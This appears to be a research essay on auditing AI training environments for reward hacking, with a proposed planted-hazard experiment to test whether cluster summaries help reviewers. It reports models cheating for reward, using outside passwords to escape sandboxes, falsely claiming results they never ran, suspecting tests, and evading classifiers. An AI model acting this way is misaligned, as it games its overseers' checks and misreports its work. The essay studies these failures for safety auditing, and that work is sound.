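A model that finds a trick in 1 of every 5 attempts needs 14 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. At 1 in 50, it needs about 150. If the trick is beyond the model's ability, no number of attempts will help. This fits Anthropic's later finding that weaker models discover more of the tricks that stronger ones later use if they get substantially more computing time and better instructions.

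A clustering program could well have grouped the login-screen tasks together, since they shared a distinctive feature and the agents all responded to it in similar ways. A summary such as "the agent meets a login screen without a password and tries common ones" would have told a designer nearly everything. The wider audit found weaknesses in half of the environments, but these would be harder to find from a map of episodes, because the map shows only what agents did and agents may rarely have used many of the weaknesses.

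The same problem would be worse in generated worlds, because they have no files or settings that auditors could inspect for tricks. An older agent might walk through a million worlds without discovering that a door opens when it backs in, while a more capable agent discovers this within an hour. The older agent's clean record would then reflect its own limited ability more than the absence of exploits.

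### Low averages and hidden faults

The same review of Mythos 5.1 shows that a low average rate of cheating can coexist with serious faults in other environments. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 judge a sample of episodes from every step of training. On a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. These figures do not cover the computer-use environments, half of which needed repair.

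A classifier for the misuse of passwords and access keys gave similarly uneven results. It never flagged Mythos 5.1 in a fixed set of older environments, but it flagged 0.43% of episodes across the full training mix, which included newer environments. A developer who tracked only the older set to compare models fairly would have missed the problem.

Attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent earlier models, Opus 4.8 flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model. Training mainly reinforces what earns a reward, so the successes matter more for what the agent learns. But the attempts indicate what agents would do if a new environment had a weakness. A cluster summary for generated worlds could usefully include both counts, for example how many agents dropped a box and how many got full marks for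 it.

### Clustering what a search has found

During the review of Mythos 5.1, people at Anthropic read clusters of model behavior, not clusters of environments. They started with transcripts that the company's monitoring had flagged as concerning. A Claude model then examined each transcript with a tool that translates a model's internal activity at a given word into a sentence. Claude looked for places where this activity differed from what the model had written. It grouped the findings into patterns of behavior, and people reviewed the groups.

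Anthropic lists ten patterns, such as leaving out a caveat that the model internally treated as important. In one transcript, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the opponent's second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although the model had no means of running the game. The model's translated activity included the phrase "never actually ran it". Anthropic judged that none of the patterns indicated significant misalignment and that they matched those in earlier models.

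This reverses the order of steps in the invented run, where the program first clusters all million episodes and a person then looks for trouble. If a model first picks out suspicious episodes and describes what is odd about each, the program clusters those descriptions. "Backed through a closed door" then gets a similar vector whether the episode is set in an office or a hospital, because the description includes little about the room.

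Filtering the episodes first also makes the fault a larger share of what is summarized. Suppose a broad search for odd events that helped the agent flags 20,000 of the million episodes, including 250 of the 500 door cases. The fault then affects 1.25% of the flagged episodes, compared with 0.05% of the full set. If the 250 cases end up in one cluster, the summarizing model reads 50 descriptions of the same fault, and its summary is mainly about that fault. A designer could read 100 such summaries in under two hours.

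The drawback is that everything depends on the first search. Episodes the search misses never reach the map, so this kind of map can't show the overall mixture or the lack of night scenes. A developer would also need an ordinary map. How well the approach works is hard to judge from Anthropic's account, because the card doesn't give the number of transcripts or findings, or the share that reviewers thought Claude had grouped wrongly.

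### Whether the repairs worked

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, two months after it described removing the faulty computer-use environments. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed system that the model was supposed to stay inside. Most scenarios could be solved only by escaping. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox.

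| Model | Used outside passwords or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from 21% to 3.1% is what one would hope to see after a developer stops rewarding models for guessing passwords, but it could have other causes, since the models differ in many ways besides those environments. A model may break fewer rules because it has better habits or because it recognizes the test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than almost any other recent Claude model, and that only its sibling Fable 5.2 was comparable. Anthropic acknowledges that such suspicion makes behavior outside tests harder to predict.

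Anthropic's larger claim is that faulty environments contribute disproportionately to bad behavior. The best evidence for this is the experiment in which it trained a model on 80 hackable environments. Anthropic also suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and that gaps in that quality control contributed to the incidents that did occur. This suspicion is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how the same models would have turned out with other environments.

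After models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, the company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and installed a classifier to detect escape attempts. It modified the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. A developer who uses a map to decide which episodes to delete faces a similar risk over many rounds of training. If the developer deletes only the kinds of cheating described in the summaries, other kinds will keep earning rewards.

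### Repairing a world that has no code

Most of Anthropic's repairs depended on being able to change an environment and check that the change worked. An engineer can give the agent a password, correct a broken test or close a gap in the network. The next episode runs in the corrected environment, and the other environments don't change.

For the generated worlds in the invented run, the possible repairs differ considerably from fault to fault:

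| Fault | Possible repair | What needs checking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No world contains a night scene | Write prompts for night scenes | Whether the world model can make dark scenes the agent can learn from |
| Dropping a box scores as delivering it | Correct the judge's rubric and score the stored videos again | Other tasks that use the same rubric |
| A door lets the agent through if it backs into it | Discard the affected worlds or train the world model further | Every kind of world, if the model changes |
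| The log holds a reward that belongs to another episode | Correct the logging code and match the rewards again | A random sample of the new matches |

The misplaced rewards are closest to Anthropic's experience because they come from ordinary code. The dropped boxes are nearly as easy to fix if the judge can tell a dropped box from a delivered one. If it can't, a better rubric won't help, and the developer needs a better judge.

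The faulty door has no line of code that developers could correct. Discarding the 500 episodes removes the known cases, but the same world model will keep generating faulty doors. Further training on recordings of closed doors might fix the problem, but it could also change how the model generates walls, gates and windows in worlds that reviewers had already approved. Anthropic could recertify repaired environments one at a time, whereas updating a world model could require reviewers to recheck everything it generates.

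A developer could leave the world model unchanged and have the judge subtract points whenever the agent passes through a closed door, so that the trick no longer raises the agent's score. This resembles the environments that Anthropic added to discourage cheating. The judge would have to detect the event reliably, which current video models often don't, and an agent might learn to pass through closed doors only where the judge has a poor view.

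Even a successful repair is harder to confirm. A tester who backs into a door and finds it solid has checked only one generated door, so the developer would need many trials to certify the generator. If a test agent backs into 300 randomly generated doors and none gives way, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such doors are faulty. That may be too weak a guarantee for a million worlds, since even 200,000 doors could include almost 2,000 faulty ones. Reducing the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials, which an automated agent could run but a person couldn't watch. The developer would also have to repeat the trials after every update to the world model and whenever a more capable test agent becomes available.

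## Testing whether a review works

Backing into 30,000 doors tests a world model for one known fault. A developer could test how well people find unknown faults by planting known hazards, called seeded hazards, in a collection, giving groups of designers different tools, and counting what each group finds. This would also test whether a map helps them more than other ways of spending the same hours. Airports already test their staff with planted hazards, and AI researchers have begun to do something similar with hidden behaviors in language models.

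### Planted threats in airport luggage

At many airports, software occasionally adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The officer checking the images, called a screener, presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted an item. Airports call this threat image projection. It gives screeners practice with threats they almost never see, and airports use the scores to help decide who needs more training.

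Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. However, the screeners found only 79% of the real items, and their hit rate on planted images was higher, rising to about 90%. A designer who finds 90% of planted hazards may likewise find fewer of the natural ones, although the score would still be useful for comparing methods.

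A score also means little if it rests on too few plants. Reliability runs from 0, when differences between people's scores are pure chance, to 1, when they are entirely real. Buser and colleagues needed roughly 100 planted images per screener to reach 0.7, and confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of the test:

r₂ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. If designers differ from one another about as much as screeners do, a test with 20 planted hazards (k = 0.2) has a reliability of only 0.32. Such a test can compare groups of designers but is too unreliable to identify the best individuals.

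### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a language model to have a hidden behavior, and people or AI agents try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found a hidden reward-hacking objective in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues. An AI agent described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) solved the same game 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%.

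A person who has learned a model's hidden behavior can't be tested on finding it again, so Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents to compare tools. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests, and tested 13 set-ups. When the agent could only chat with the model, it identified the behavior in 35.5% of attempts. With the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, it succeeded in 58%.

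One set-up resembles a map that lets its reader open episodes. A program held conversations with the target model, selected the 50 most concerning or bizarre, and summarized them. The agent could read all the summaries and open any transcript, yet its success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. The summaries helped with some behaviors, such as a habit of deferring to users, which the agent discovered in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without the summaries. But it discovered a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, compared with 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

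Sheshadri and colleagues attribute much of this to the narrow range of scenarios in the program's conversations. The readers were also AI agents, and nobody had clustered the transcripts. Still, the result suggests that a designer could miss a hazard because the summaries drew attention to something else.

People can do badly even when they have the full record. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 25 people with AI assistance and 90 minutes per transcript fully identified only 17% of planted flaws and did not reliably tell flawed research from sound research.

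### A proposed experiment

None of these tests involved cluster summaries of generated worlds, so the question about maps needs its own experiment. The design proposed here borrows the sizes of the invented training run. Researchers start with a million episodes in 500 clusters and make ten copies of the collection. They plant about 20 hazards in each copy, different ones every time, and remake the map. Reusing the other episodes and their descriptions keeps the cost down. Each copy gets about four hazards of each of the five kinds, for example:

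| Kind | Example | How to plant it | Correct change to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | No world contains stairs | Replace every episode that has stairs | Generate worlds with stairs |
| Concentrated | Spilling a drink scores as serving it | Give the judge a faulty rubric for that task | Correct the rubric and score the episodes again |
| Diffuse | A cup refills itself after the agent drinks | Generate cases with an altered world model and spread them over all clusters | Discard the cases and repair the world model |
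| Shows only after a certain action | A wall gives way if the agent crouches | Alter the world model and have an agent crouch in some episodes | Repair the world model and test more walls |
| Outside the content | Some scores belong to the previous episode | Shift the scores in the log | Match scores to episodes again |

The concentrated and diffuse hazards should have the same number of cases, perhaps 500 each. Otherwise a difference in how often readers find them could reflect how common they are instead of how they are spread.

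Researchers also have to check that each hazard works before anyone looks for it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models and found only 7 that showed their planted behavior clearly enough. In generated worlds, a test agent could crouch beside a few hundred of the altered walls to see how many give way.

For faults in the judge or the log, a program could record every time an agent benefits from one. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, built such a check into text games. They hid solution files and bugs where an agent could find them, and a program recorded each use. On average, the 12 models they ranked exploited a planted weakness in 17% of runs. The rate was 35% for bugs in the game's code but 4% for a file that let a player tamper with its opponent's instructions,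 so researchers can't assume that agents will use whatever they plant.

Six groups of designers then review the copies:

| Group | What its readers get |
|---|---|
| Map alone | Cluster sizes and summaries |
| Random episodes | Episodes drawn from the whole collection, with scores |
| Stratified spot-check | One episode from each cluster, with scores |
| Targeted search | A model that scans every episode for any hazard the reader names |
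| Map and episodes | The map, with freedom to open any episode |
| Wrong map | Plausible summaries that belong to other clusters |

Each reviewer has up to 25 hours, enough to watch 500 episodes, one from each cluster. Reviewers who have only the map need a little over 8 hours to read it once and may stop early. Researchers should record everyone's findings after the first 500 minutes and again at the end, because the method that is ahead after a day could fall behind over a week.

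The wrong map serves as a placebo. Researchers should take its summaries from a separate collection of similar worlds with no planted hazards, and attach them to clusters of similar size. Shuffling the summaries within a copy wouldn't remove enough information, because the list would still contain the sentence about spilled drinks, just beside the wrong cluster. If readers with the wrong map finish as confident as those with the real one, their confidence came from having something to read. All participants should know beforehand that some of the material may be wrong.

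Earlier placebo tests suggest that this could happen. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people estimated ages using a model that explained its predictions. They rated random explanations 4.71 out of 7 for ease of understanding, compared with 5.37 for the best ones, and faulty explanations did not significantly reduce their trust in the model. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) had language models judge forecasts of a household's energy use. Written explanations raised the models' confidence but did not improve their accuracy on any of five tasks. A placebo condition showed that confidence rose because text was present, whatever its content. But content can affect performance. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people solving chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after useful explanations than after empty ones.

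### What to measure

Readers should state in each report what is wrong, where it happens, how sure they are and what to change in training. Two judges who don't know which group the reader is in compare each report with the list of planted hazards. A hazard counts as found only if the reader explains it correctly, and the researchers keep a separate count for each kind of hazard.

The worlds will also contain natural faults, so a report that matches nothing on the list isn't necessarily a false alarm. The judges should open the episodes and call the report a false alarm only if they can't confirm the fault. They should count confirmed natural faults separately, since finding them is the real purpose of a review, and they should count every false alarm. AuditBench lets its agent make ten predictions and counts the attempt as a success if any is right. That rule is reasonable for comparing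 tools, but in this test it would reward readers for reporting everything.

Graders score the proposed change separately from whether the reader found the hazard, because a reader could notice the spilled drinks and still make a bad change to training by deleting every café.

At the end, readers estimate what share of the planted hazards they found. The illusion is this estimate minus the share they actually found. The number of hazards should vary between copies, perhaps from 15 to 25, so that readers can't work out their share by counting the hazards they found. Researchers should also record how many hours each reader spent.

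Asking readers whether the summaries helped would be a poor substitute for these measures. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) summarized transcripts of a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. A model used the summaries to generate 14 hypotheses about how the player changed during training. Three experts rated the hypotheses' helpfulness at an average of 0.90 out of 1. But only 3 of the 14 made language-model judges significantly better at telling early transcripts from late ones, and only one summary-based hypothesis improved accuracy in a further test with 32 people. The excerpts were short, which made it hard to apply hypotheses about long-term strategy, but nothing in the experts' ratings indicated that so few hypotheses would help.

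### How many hazards and readers

Suppose one method finds 50% of the hazards and another finds 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, each group must judge

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

independent hazards. The 0.6 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen significance level and chance of detection.

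Hazards judged by the same reader aren't independent, because a careful reader will do well on many of them and a tired one badly. If each reader judges m hazards and the results from one reader have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 hazards per reader and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group needs about 182 hazards, or ten readers. The six groups together need 60 people and up to 1,500 hours. With a correlation of 0.2, each group would need 23 readers, so a small pilot to estimate the correlation would be worth running first.

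It would be a mistake to save money by having all ten readers review the same copy. If a summary leaves out a hazard, everyone who reads that map will miss it, so ten people reading one map provide much less evidence than ten people reading ten maps. In the proposed design, each copy has one reader from every group, which also tests all the methods on the same hazards.

These figures are for a single comparison, which the researchers should choose in advance. Comparing the map alone with random episodes seems the natural choice. To compare the map with each of the five other groups, they could require significance at the 1% level for each comparison, which raises the number from 93 to 139 and the readers per group from 10 to 14.

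Results for each kind of hazard will be less precise, because ten readers judge about 40 hazards of each kind. That is roughly enough to tell 50% from 80%, but not 50% from 70%.

### Predicting what agents will do wrong

A designer could find every planted hazard without knowing which ones will affect the agent. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an experiment in which leaky tests in a coding environment changed a model's score on held-out problems by only 0.20 points. A second test should therefore have readers predict what agents trained in these worlds will do wrong.

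After the review, each reader gets a list of possible behaviors, such as "spills drinks in offices", and gives the probability that the trained agent will show each one. The developer then trains an agent in each copy and another in the collection without planted hazards, to see which behaviors the hazards caused. The Brier score measures the error:

Brier score = Σ (p − y)² ÷ N

Here p is the reader's probability, y is 1 if the behavior appears and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of behaviors. A lower score is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Suppose a designer gives a 70% chance that the agent will spill drinks in cafés and a 20% chance that it will in offices, and it spills them in both. The designer found the fault but didn't expect the habit to spread to offices, so the score is (0.09 + 0.64) ÷ 2 = 0.365, worse than answering 50% to both.

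*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces more than 5,000 questions of this kind and tests AI forecasters on 426 of them. Each question asks whether training a given language model on a given dataset would make a given kind of bad behavior more common. Leading models that answered directly scored 0.48 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more structured procedure scored 0.80. In this procedure, a model samples the dataset and writes a short report on its faults and how common they are. A reader model then rates how strongly those faults push toward bad behavior, and a simple formula combines the ratings with results from earlier training runs and the target model's existing behavior.

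This is encouraging for maps because the report, like a map, is a short description of a large collection. But at least a tenth of the rows in the flawed datasets were bad examples, which made their faults at least 200 times as common as one that affects 0.05% of episodes. The models also learned by imitating examples, not from reward.

The forecasts also need a baseline. About 22% of the bad behaviors in the main test became more common, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right 78% of the time. Answering 22% to every question would have given a Brier score of about 0.17, compared with 0.134 for the structured procedure. In the experiment on maps, the readers given the wrong map can provide the baseline, because they know the task and have read plausible text but have no information about these worlds.

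### Where planted hazards could mislead

Planted hazards may be easier to find than natural ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. About 34% looked wrong, either because the item didn't fit the image properly or because the scene was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images where the software had added the item to loose belongings in a tray, but only 8% of those where it had added the item to a bag. An altered world model could leave similar traces, such as a slight blur on every self-refilling cup.

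Researchers could test whether planted faults are realistic enough by showing judges a planted fault beside a natural one from an earlier run and asking which is planted. If the judges are right about half the time, the planted faults are realistic enough. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used a related measure of how hard staged transcripts are to distinguish from real ones. Giving the program that staged the transcripts real system prompts, tools and code raised the staged transcripts' average score from 4.6% to 32.8%.

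The way researchers plant a fault can also change which tools find it. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, took 80 small models with hidden decision rules and planted the same rules again with a different training method. The better the new method preserved a model's general abilities, the more it improved the success of one of the nine tools they tried. So it seems wise to plant each kind of hazard in at least two ways. Even then, it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviors also helps with natural ones, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes about auditing games.

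Readers who expect planted hazards may also look harder than they would in ordinary work. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed fewer cancers in an announced test than when the same cases were slipped into their normal work. None of the radiologists reported recognizing an added case during normal work, and all six who took the later test found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The announced test also had far more cancers, so expectation was probably only part of the reason. A developer could similarly slip a few hazards into its regular reviews over several months, as long as someone removes them before training starts. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it planted nothing there. A designer might likewise dismiss a real fault after being told that nothing was planted.

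Planted hazards can only test whether readers catch problems that someone has already imagined. The best available way to test for others is to keep the readers' reports and score them again after training has exposed more faults. Training would probably expose many. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an AI system trained by reinforcement learning, whose developers audited its environments before training and still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. If map readers had reported more of these faults beforehand than readers of random episodes, that would be better evidence than any result with planted faults. This method would still miss faults that training never exposes.

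### Results that would favor each side

The case for the map would be strong if readers with the real map found many more hazards than readers with the wrong one, and if their confidence roughly matched the share of hazards they found. The group with both the map and episodes would also need to find more hazards than the spot-check group without raising more false alarms. Both groups can watch episodes but only one has the map, so that result would justify the hours spent reading summaries. Better predictions about the trained agents would strengthen the case further.

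The critics would be right about false assurance if the real and wrong maps made readers equally confident and the real one helped them find few additional hazards. It would be worse if readers with both the map and the episodes found fewer hazards than readers with the episodes alone. This would mean the summaries had drawn their attention away from hazards they would otherwise have noticed, as seems to have happened to the agents in AuditBench.

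If the experiment found no difference between the groups, the map could still have a useful advantage that the experiment was too small to detect. With ten readers per group and a correlation of 0.05, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 14 percentage points.

The existing evidence suggests that the map would do well on concentrated hazards and badly on diffuse ones and on faults in the log. Its average score would then depend on how many hazards of each kind the researchers planted. If the map found 90% of concentrated hazards and 10% of diffuse ones, it would score 70% on a test with three concentrated hazards for every diffuse one, and 30% if that ratio were reversed. The two sides should therefore agree on the mix before the experiment starts, and judge the map by its results on each kind of hazard.
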